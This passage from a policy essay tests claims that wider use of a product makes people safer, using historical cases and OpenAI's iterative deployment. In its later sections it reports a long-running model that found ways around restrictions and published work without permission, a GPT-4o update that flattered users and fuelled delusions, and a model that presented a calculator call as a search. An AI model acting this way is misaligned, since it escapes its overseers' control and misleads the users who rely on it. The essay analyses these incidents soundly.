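The judge refused a new trial in early June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July, with detailed arguments to follow. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes Meta's position that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The jury decided only what had happened to one person, Kaley, so its verdict does not show that the average teenager is worse off. The jury could still be right about her even though the experiments found small average effects.

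A second Los Angeles trial, involving two more teenagers, produced no verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one just before the trial and with the other after jury selection had begun. Snap settled with both on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits remain.

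In March, a New Mexico jury reached a separate verdict, ordering Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. In August, a judge in the state ordered the company to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta received a $25 billion penalty there in October in a different dispute, over privacy and hate speech, and has said it will appeal.

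The largest case ended without a verdict when Meta settled with nearly every state for up to about $17 billion over ten years, eight days after a federal trial began in August. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the main terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and an independent auditor can take concerns to the states. These protections came almost 16 years after Instagram launched, a delay that OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility* cites as a warning for AI developers.

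If YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour. Meta argues that they should, because teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". That may be right, although adults who left Facebook in the 2018 experiment also spent slightly less time on other social media. Scientific American reports that the settlement also sets up a foundation for research on teenagers' wellbeing online, which could help to test Meta's claim.

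### Outside researchers' loss of data

Such research has become harder in other ways. In 2023 Twitter ended the free access to data that academics had relied on, and reportedly charged large users at least $42,000 a month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to see which posts were spreading. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes more kinds of data, but researchers must apply for access, and most news organisations do not qualify.

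The 2020 election experiments gave academics unusually good access, but on Meta's terms. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta's staff controlled the raw data and knew which questions the data could be used to answer.

European law now requires large platforms to share some data with qualified researchers. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too difficult, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X is generally secretive, but it publishes the notes, ratings and code for Community Notes, which allowed outsiders to discover that the notes are accurate but usually come too late.

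## Tests for a claim that wider use improves safety

Eight questions from the historical cases are worth asking a company that says wider use of its product makes people safer. The company can answer most of them before it expands sales. One question is whether anyone can check how well the safety measure works. Outsiders could check this for the notes on X, which is rare among social media companies' safety measures.

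### 1. Does the company state the mechanism and whom it protects?

In its 2012 letter to investors, Facebook praised connecting people but did not explain how an extra user would prevent an injury, so nobody could test its argument as a safety claim. If a vaccine maker says that its product blocks 90% of transmission and therefore protects newborns who cannot be vaccinated, researchers can test that claim.

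A claim passes if it is specific enough that it could be proved wrong. It fails if it relies on the product's general merits, or if the company uses evidence for one mechanism to support another. For example, proof that a lamp replaces candles does not show that it protects the neighbours.

### 2. Does the company count total harm as well as the harm rate?

Between 1921 and 1966, American road deaths fell per mile but rose in total, so a falling rate doesn't show that total harm fell. A company passes this test if it publishes both the number of harms and the amount of use, and uses the same measures every year. It fails if it gives only a rate, or switches from totals to rates without explanation, as the American Chemistry Council did with sulphur emissions.

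A count of harm should cover both the product and whatever it replaces. If the old product is more dangerous, harm from it may be falling faster than harm from the new one is rising.

### 3. Is the comparison a realistic alternative?

According to Needleman and Gee, the Surgeon General had meant to spend two or three days of the 1925 conference on alternatives to lead, but the meeting ended in under seven hours. Government tests in 1933 found that gasoline with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded gasoline, but nobody published the report. Cigarette makers similarly neglected an alternative when they compared light cigarettes with regular ones and ignored quitting.

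*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends judging AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of earlier technologies such as search engines. That baseline is sensible for deciding whether to allow a product at all, but a claim that wider use improves safety passes only if the company also compares its plan with a smaller release, a later one or a safer version. A comparison with only the worst product on the market is not enough.

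### 4. Could the monitoring have detected the harm?

The 1926 study of leaded gasoline was too small and too short to rule out an illness that was uncommon or slow to develop. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives a modern equivalent. A company follows 6,000 patients for six months and sees no liver failure. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 1 case per 1,000 patients a year. If the normal rate is 1 in 100,000, the drug could multiply the risk a hundredfold without causing a single case during the study.

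A dataset large enough to show a reduction in common harms may be too small to show one in rare harms. Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant result. But average drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so a car no safer than they are would still have had none about 30% of the time.

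Monitoring sometimes measures the wrong thing. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply may be acceptable, but months of reassurance could make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. They present this as a scenario to investigate, and argue that only evidence about sustained use can show that such use is safe.

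A company passes this test if it calculates, before the study starts, the smallest harm the study could detect, and follows people for longer than the harm takes to appear. A claim of "no known cases" does not pass unless the company also gives the smallest detectable harm and the length of follow-up.

### 5. Can outsiders obtain the data and publish?

Yandell Henderson declined to join the industry-funded study of leaded gasoline and called for an unbiased one. Soon afterwards he lost his contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission called leaded gasoline "entirely safe" and ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising it.

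One example of a pass is the federal emissions database, which economists used to test Responsible Care without the industry's permission. A company fails if it can veto publication, or if it releases a count of harms but withholds the amount of use. Releasing a lot of material is not enough to pass either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large volumes of technically complex material.

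### 6. Which result would make the company restrict use, and has it ever done so at a cost?

A company passes this test if it publishes a figure and a deadline, gives the decision to someone who is not responsible for sales, and can point to a time when it gave up revenue for safety. A promise to "take concerns seriously" fails. Robert Kehoe's promise to end sales if leaded gasoline proved dangerous also fails, because he did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it. Facebook's decision to stop rewarding the angry emoji is weak evidence of restraint, because users' activity did not fall.

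### 7. Can the company withdraw the product if the claim proves wrong?

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash. Ending sales of leaded gasoline did not remove the lead already in soil and sediment, where levels remain high.

A product passes the recall test if its maker can find every unit and stop it, which rules out products that copy themselves, leave something harmful behind, or are so addictive that users cannot give them up. Software can be as hard to recall as lead. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that it compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day, and that Morris could not shut it off when he tried.

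### 8. Do those who bear the risk have a say or a remedy?

Children beside busy roads had neither in 1926. Smokers' injuries did eventually cost the cigarette companies money. A 1998 settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years, but the settlement came some four decades after strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer.

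One test is whether the people exposed to a product can object before it spreads, and whether the company has the money to compensate them for any harm afterwards. A company fails if its contracts block lawsuits, or if the harm is so diffuse that no victim could prove its cause. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that society should decide which risks are tolerable. AI developers that choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards are making that decision for everyone else. The paper accepts that a model's capabilities are a reasonable starting point for an assessment.

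### Four checks for self-regulation

When an industry argues that it should grow because it polices itself well, the claim needs four further checks: who takes part in the self-policing, whether anyone measures outcomes, who inspects, and what the penalty is for a failure.

| Check | Responsible Care before 2005 | Chemical distributors' code | Nuclear operators' institute (INPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
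| Who joins | large firms in dirty branches, often dirtier than their peers | members of one trade association | every American operator |
| Outcomes | the government measured them, the code did not | no known study | shutdowns, radiation doses and accidents |
| Inspector | the company itself, with optional reviews | outside reviewers | institute staff and rival operators |
| Penalty | no known expulsions | 12 expulsions | dearer insurance, pressure from peers, the federal regulator |

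The penalty is the hardest part to arrange. Lenox (2003) notes in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that some New England lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfish, and that medieval fairs in Champagne threw out traders who broke their agreements. A modern trade association cannot legally destroy a member's property, and competition law stops its members from jointly boycotting a rival. Fines may raise legal problems too. A company that dislikes its punishment can resign and still benefit from any improvement in the industry's reputation.

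A penalty under an industry's code works only if members would lose a lot by leaving, as nuclear operators and chemical distributors would. Before accepting a code as a reason for growth, a government could ask what members would lose.

### The historical cases against the tests

The next table omits Responsible Care because the chemical industry did not claim that selling more chemicals made people safer. Its entries are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

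| Test | Leaded gasoline | Low-tar cigarettes | Social media | Nuclear power | Airlines | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanism | no | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Total harm | no | no | no | yes | yes | partly |
| 3. Alternative | no | no | partly | no | no | partly |
| 4. Detection | no | no | partly | partly | yes | partly |
| 5. Outsiders | no | no | partly | partly | yes | yes |
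| 6. Restriction | partly | no | partly | by order | by order | unclear |
| 7. Withdrawal | no | no | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| 8. Say or remedy | no | late | late | partly | partly | partly |

Ethyl gets a "partly" for restriction because suspending sales in 1925 must have cost it money, but it acted only after several bans and never again stopped selling because of a safety finding. In nuclear power and aviation, regulators imposed the costliest restrictions.

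The claims about nuclear power and aviation fail the third test, even though both industries became much safer. The figures compare each industry with its own past, and nobody has shown how safe it would have been if it had been smaller or grown more slowly.

Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes, but it assumes that every mile replaces a mile of average human driving, so its rating for total harm is "partly". It does not appear to have named an injury rate at which it would take its cars off the road.

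### An invented heater, tested

Suppose a company sells an electric room heater. After three winters it announces that fires per evening of use have fallen by 60%, that nobody has died, and that every sale makes the whole street safer.

The announcement combines two mechanisms by which the heater might improve safety, replacing more dangerous heaters and protecting neighbours. The second works only if there are fewer fires overall. In the first winter, customers used the heater on 2 million evenings and had 10 fires, or 5 per million evenings. In the third winter, they used it on 20 million evenings and had 40 fires, or 2 per million. The number of fires from the heater quadrupled even though the rate fell by 60%.

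Old heaters cause 4 fires per million evenings, twice the new heater's rate. But according to a survey, only 40% of the new heater's use, or 8 million evenings, replaces an old heater. The rest is in rooms that people used to leave unheated. The company could instead have sold the new heater only to people who traded in an old one, or fitted old heaters with a cut-off switch that prevents a quarter of their fires.

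| Choice for the third winter | Fires caused by new heaters | Fires from old heaters prevented | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to anyone | 40 | 32 | 8 more |
| Sell only for a trade-in | 16 | 32 | 16 fewer |
| Fit switches to old heaters | 0 | 8 | 8 fewer |

Although the heater is safer than what it replaces, selling it to everybody causes more fires than not selling it. The trade-in plan is the best of the three options.

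The absence of deaths is weak evidence that the new heater is safer. A typical home uses its heater on 100 evenings each winter, so the record covers 300,000 home-winters. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1 death per 100,000 home-winters. Old heaters kill one person per 400,000 home-winters, so the new heater could be four times as deadly without anyone knowing. Its thermostat also tends to wear out after five winters, and the oldest unit of the new model has been through only three.

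Fire brigades record fires but do not know how often people use each model, and the company publishes only its rate. The company therefore fails the fifth test, but it could quickly fix this by releasing the number of evenings of use.

The heater's maker does better on restraint. In the second winter it halted sales for six weeks to redesign a plug and lost $3 million. But it has not set a fire rate at which it would halt sales again. In a recall, it could reach only the 35% of owners who registered, leaving 130,000 of the 200,000 heaters in use.

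Neighbours had no say in this, though they can sue. Forty fires causing an average of $200,000 in damage cost $8 million, but the company has only $5 million of insurance.

The results support changing how the heater is released rather than banning it. The company could sell it only to customers who trade in an old heater, register each buyer at the till, publish its data, and test worn thermostats in a laboratory before the oldest heaters reach their fifth winter.

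### How much evidence policy should demand

Waiting for better evidence also does harm, because each winter without the trade-in plan means 16 extra fires. A government that restricts a product has the same problem as a company that holds it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm.

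Some people want strong evidence before governments impose restrictions. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, he argued that policy had to be based on empirical evidence. That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. This position is reasonable because a bad law can last for decades.

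Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the answer depends on the kind of rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. But they think thin evidence is a reason to hurry with process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, report incidents or commission outside assessments. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Without process rules, they argue, the missing evidence may never appear, because companies have good reason not to record dangers if those records could later be used against them in court.

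They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had business ties that their article did not list. Those ties are a reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study of a few leading universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some time worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Such ties make it risky to wait for proof from researchers paid by the industry, as the Public Health Service did with lead.

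The chemical industry's record only partly supports the case for process rules. Responsible Care consisted almost entirely of process requirements, and outside certification of them had no detectable effect on emissions. But the federal duty to report emissions is also a process rule, and nobody could have discovered the lack of effect without it. The 1988 rule requiring nuclear operators to analyse their own risks was apparently followed by fewer disruptions. Process rules seem to help most when they produce figures that someone else can use, or make engineers study a danger they would otherwise ignore. Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering a model practically negligible, which is fair for filing a form but less so for a full outside assessment.

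### False alarms and hindsight

Anyone who already knows that lead damages children's brains can easily design a test that leaded gasoline fails. A fair critic would ask how products that looked just as suspicious but turned out to be harmless would do on the same test.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases qualified: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the others had never led to regulation or involved a different risk from the one in dispute.

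Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Their definition makes a false alarm hard to prove, and if all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 33. Most of the 88 cases also came from a few critics' books, so they are not a fair sample of regulation. Such a list might also miss useful products that a rule kept off the market. The study does show that many of the critics' favourite examples are poor ones. The swine flu case also shows that precaution can kill, since the government's mass vaccination campaign led to some deaths.

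The table of historical cases has a similar weakness. The tests were derived from the cases in the table, so their success in sorting those cases proves little. A better trial would be to apply the tests now to products whose effects are still unknown and check the results in 20 years.

Still, people could have applied several of the tests at the time. The committee on leaded gasoline warned about the limits of its own study, and cigarette companies knew decades before the public that smoking-machine results could be misleading. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which uses tobacco and oil as cautionary cases, says that it does not assume AI companies share those industries' motives. It also describes seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as cases where regulation supported both innovation and public trust.

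A claim can fail these tests and still be true. A smoke alarm company that published nothing would fail the fifth test even if its alarms worked. The first five tests assess the evidence for a claim, and failing them means only that the evidence is missing. The last three mostly assess how much damage would follow if the claim were false. Even if a company is right about its product, it could be reckless to sell it everywhere with no way to recall it.

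### Sudden and irreversible harm

Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster and exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. By the calculation behind the rule of three, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%. When harm comes all at once, the harm rate may be zero until the disaster happens, so the second test gives no warning.

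When a product could cause a catastrophe, the seventh test, on withdrawal, matters most, and the fourth and sixth have to change. The company must monitor warning signs instead of injuries, as nuclear plant operators do when they count automatic shutdowns, and must agree to stop when it sees them. People at risk also need a say beforehand, because compensation is useless to them after a catastrophe. For slow harms that a company can reverse, the tests on total harm and outsiders' access to data are more useful, because there is time to notice a bad trend.

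Suppose a company can expand sales now or spend a year on a study that will settle whether its claim is true. If it is true, expanding now saves 100 lives during that year. If it is false, expanding costs 100. If the company can withdraw the product at the end of the year, expanding is the better choice whenever the claim is more likely true than false. But if the product cannot be withdrawn and would go on killing 100 people a year for 50 years, a mistake costs 5,000 lives. The claim then has to be more than 98% likely to be true:

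5,000 / (5,000 + 100) ≈ 0.98

The probability is the weak point in this calculation. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the chance of a catastrophe from human-level AI because there are no past cases. If so, anyone could block any product by imagining a large enough disaster. A critic should therefore have to describe how the disaster would happen and support the steps with experiments, models or established science. This is easier than meeting a standard that requires people to have already been harmed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

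Kehoe wanted the burden of proof on critics and Henderson wanted it on sellers, whatever the scale of use. It makes more sense to shift the burden from critics to the company as the stakes rise. For a small release that the company can reverse, critics should have to show harm, provided that the company collects and shares the data they need to do so. Before each larger release, the company should have to show that the last one went well and that it could stop the next one and pay for the harm if it went badly. The heater company's trade-in plan comes close to meeting this standard. The 16 fires under the plan would cost about $3.2 million, which the company's insurance covers, and registering buyers at the till would let the company trace the heaters.

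## AI developers on learning from release and broad access

OpenAI releases its models in steps and says it learns from each one how to make the next safer. This is close to the rule that a company should show how its last release went before making a larger one. But it doesn't follow that the widest release is the safest, because a company can also learn from a small one.

### OpenAI's argument at its strongest

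The argument for learning from release is that testing beforehand cannot find every problem. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could not predict every problem from theory and had to test its systems in the real world. Hundreds of millions of people bring a chatbot questions, moods and misunderstandings that a team of testers would not anticipate.

If AI also improves step by step, mistakes with today's models are likely to do less harm than mistakes with stronger ones, and the lessons from early use may prevent more harm than that use causes. Suppose wide use of the current model causes 100 injuries, and the lessons prevent a tenth of the 5,000 injuries its successor would otherwise cause. The release then prevents 400 more injuries than it causes.

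Lehane's June 2026 essay adds that societies become resilient by using AI. For example, a bank that has lost money to a few clumsy voice clones may stop accepting a voice as proof of identity before the clones become perfect. A laboratory cannot learn this for the bank. If OpenAI held its models back for three years and then released a much stronger one, banks, schools and courts would have to adjust to the whole change at once.

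OpenAI accepts in its 2025 statement that a future model's risks may be unacceptable even given its benefits. OpenAI might then restrict the model to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only the model's outputs, such as the formula for a drug the model designed.

The invented calculation also changes if a smaller release is possible. If a release a tenth as large causes 10 injuries, and engineers learn enough from it to prevent 450 later ones, it prevents 440 on balance. That is 40 more than the wide release, even though engineers learn more from the wide release. A company that argues for wide access because of what it can learn needs real numbers of this kind, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

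### What the company learns and what society learns

OpenAI's engineers need records of what went wrong and time to fix it, and they soon stop learning from further examples of the same fault. Society's adaptation depends more on how widely AI is used, because every bank, school and court has to change its own practices. Helping society adapt is therefore a better argument for giving everybody AI than helping engineers learn.

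It is weaker as an argument about safety, though. The bank's new rule protects customers from a danger that AI created, so they end up roughly as safe as they were before voice cloning. Early exposure leaves them better off only if voice cloning would have arrived anyway, perhaps from another company.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposed adaptation as a complement to controls on which systems companies build and how those systems spread. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of use. Under this definition, another million users are part of what society has to adapt to, not a form of adaptation.

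In *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI co-founder Zaremba recalls that electricity brought fires and electrocutions after Thomas Edison's first power station lit up Manhattan in 1882. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, an electrical code and independent testing bodies eventually made it safe. As with cars, these measures came after people had died. "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe," Zaremba writes, which is hard to reconcile with Lehane's claim about access. Lehane complained in 2025 that people considered the social effects of railways, electricity and the internet only long after most of the population had adopted them.

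Nobody seems to have measured whether places that use more AI become more resilient to it. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable and how resilient a country is to the risks of advanced AI, which could be used to compare countries. But countries with many AI users tend to be rich and to have strong institutions already, so the comparison would suffer from a selection effect. A developer could provide better evidence by releasing a new product region by region in random order. Economists used Facebook's college-by-college opening in roughly this way to measure its effect on students. If the regions with earlier access then lost less money to fraud when the next model arrived, that would support Lehane's claim.

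The same month as Lehane's essay, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that gives different reasons for free access. OpenAI says it offers ChatGPT free so that everyone can take part in the opportunities AI creates, and that it wants to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. For safety, the agenda mainly lists government evaluations, public reports of incidents, and independent audits of protections for teenagers.

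### Failures that appeared in limited use

OpenAI's best evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss comes from a model released only for limited use inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI monitored its use and found that it misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying until it found a way round. Sometimes it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together produced something nobody would have approved.

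OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions better on long tasks, and it built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, in the several weeks to 20 July, saw no serious evasion of the safeguards.

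OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but the experience supports that conclusion only for a small release. OpenAI writes that it could identify the problems and pause access because the deployment was "limited and monitored". A public release might have revealed the same faults sooner, but it would have exposed far more people, and staff could not have watched the sessions as closely. OpenAI's account also omits how many sessions there were and how often they went wrong, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate before or after the repairs.

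Even this small release had effects that OpenAI could not undo. In one case, the model published some of its work on a public website without permission, and people had already used the work by the time OpenAI took it down. The work was harmless, and they found it useful.

### Replaying old conversations before a release

A month earlier, OpenAI had described Deployment Simulation, a way to learn about a new model before its release, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

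The researchers start with a real conversation between a user and an older model and remove identifying details. They delete the older model's last reply and have the new model write its own. Another AI model checks the new reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. If it finds 30 cases of one kind in 100,000 replies, the forecast for that behaviour is 30 per 100,000 replies. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecasts were.

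The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In 13 comparisons, the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

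Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers can probably reduce.

Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was also no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. Many of the rates had barely changed, so that assumption was hard to improve on. The simulation was more accurate than the assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that did change substantially. A company most needs to know about these large changes, but it cannot tell beforehand which behaviours they will affect.

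OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. More than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT in 2025, according to OpenAI's *The Prompt* (2025). If each had sent one message a week, a behaviour at that limit would have occurred about 3,500 times a week. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. The researchers also test one reply at a time, so they cannot see how months of conversation affect a person.

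Deployment Simulation gives the learning argument some support, because it depends on replaying past users' conversations. But it needs little use. If 700 million people each held one conversation a week, they would produce 1.3 million conversations in under 20 minutes. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. A fresh and varied sample helps, and a few million users could probably supply one. The method also lets engineers find some faults that the public would otherwise have had to discover.

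A replay could do damage if the model acts on a computer, so the researchers had another AI model imitate the files and websites that the new model would have used. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. With enough background information, the imitation became so realistic that a third model could hardly tell it from a real session.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

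On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began agreeing with people far too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledges that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions.

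OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. By the next day every free user had the earlier version back, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), which puts the number of active users at 500 million. As the learning argument predicts, wide use made a fault obvious within three days, and OpenAI could reverse the update because the model ran on its own servers. The rollback did not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

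But learning from use had helped cause the fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) explains that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so training on these ratings made the model's replies more agreeable. Facebook's score for comments and reshares had a similar defect, and collecting far more data would not have corrected either measure.

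OpenAI had also released the update to a small number of users first, but this did not help. Those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched anyway. A small release is useful only if the company measures the right thing and is willing to act on a doubtful result.

Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the fuller one to a good report on a computer outage. He noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since launch. The April update therefore changed a familiar product, and lessons from earlier updates should apply best to changes of that kind.

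### A small share of a very large number

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that is more than a million people in the first group and about half a million in the second.

These are estimates of how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not of how many it harms. In US government surveys, about one adult in 20 reports having had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many such people. A chatbot may persuade some of them to call a friend or a doctor and may make others worse. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to compare people in distress who talked to a chatbot with similar people who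 talked to somebody else or to nobody.

The figures do show why a low failure rate is not enough. OpenAI also reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%. Typical conversations are easier than these, so the 9% should not be applied to a million people. But if failures in real conversations fell by the same proportion, use would have to grow to about two and a half times its earlier level to cancel the improvement, much as growth in driving outweighed the fall in American deaths per mile. ChatGPT had about 500 million users in April 2025, and OpenAI wrote of "a billion-plus" in 2026.

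### Whether society can keep up

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will have time to adapt to AI because putting a technology to use takes longer than inventing it. A laboratory may build a better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades and to spread most slowly where errors are dangerous. They favour building resilience over restricting powerful models to a few organisations.

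Their essay is a good argument against panic and some restrictions on access, but it gives less support to a company that promotes adoption. In their account, people are safe partly because hospitals and factories are slow to adopt AI. A company that persuades a hospital to move faster shortens the delay that was supposed to protect patients. Individuals have also adopted AI quickly, with ChatGPT going from no users to more than a billion in about four years.

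The main reply is that a new model may differ too much from the last one for the lessons to apply. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports the view of Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. Trager doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that description. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports OpenAI's approach for present models but expects existing precautions to stop working at some point, probably just as models become more dangerous. He argues that when a technology improves exponentially, a developer that waits for visible damage will respond too late. He thinks releasing in steps is a good policy "if and only if" the developer also uses it to work out when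 to stop.

The long-running model of July 2026 partly supports this. Tests that OpenAI had designed for shorter tasks failed because of the model's persistence, so earlier lessons were not enough. OpenAI noticed in time, but only a limited group had access to the model.

Mowshowitz also points out that a release has effects beyond what people learn from it. ChatGPT set off a surge of interest in and spending on similar models, and it brought OpenAI a great deal of capital. If that money made stronger models arrive a year sooner, society lost a year to prepare for them. Any estimate of how much people have adapted by using ChatGPT should subtract that loss, though it is very hard to measure.

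The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, helped plan the 2019 release of GPT-2. He rejected OpenAI's explanation that it had at first withheld the model because it expected a sudden leap in AI. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He worried that, under the new account, people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern. Nolan adds that the 2025 statement did not mention staged deployment, in which a small group tries a model before a larger group does.

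Brundage described something close to Kehoe's rule for lead, but OpenAI has since moved away from it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue the most advanced training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments about the risk a system poses. The same month, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. Both proposals put more of the burden on developers, but neither requires them to show that a wider release is safer than a smaller one.

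The absence of a visible disaster from wide access so far is weak evidence that such access is safe. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, observes that the most alarming behaviour has been found inside the leading laboratories, because hardly anyone else yet has models that strong. He would like to use the contrast between the laboratories and the outside world to argue for spreading AI widely, but says this would be "dishonest rhetoric".

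### The eight tests applied to broad access

The assessment in the table applies to the claim that broad access to OpenAI's models itself makes people safer. The narrower claim that OpenAI learns from use would get a better assessment.

| Test | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanism | partly | OpenAI names learning and adaptation, but not the injuries that more users would prevent |
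| 2. Total harm | no | it has published rates of distress and of bad replies, but no regular count of people harmed |
| 3. Alternative | no | it has not compared a wide release with a smaller or later one |
| 4. Detection | partly | Deployment Simulation has a stated limit, but it cannot detect slow or very rare harm |
| 5. Outsiders | partly | outside assessors now work at OpenAI, but most conversation records are private |
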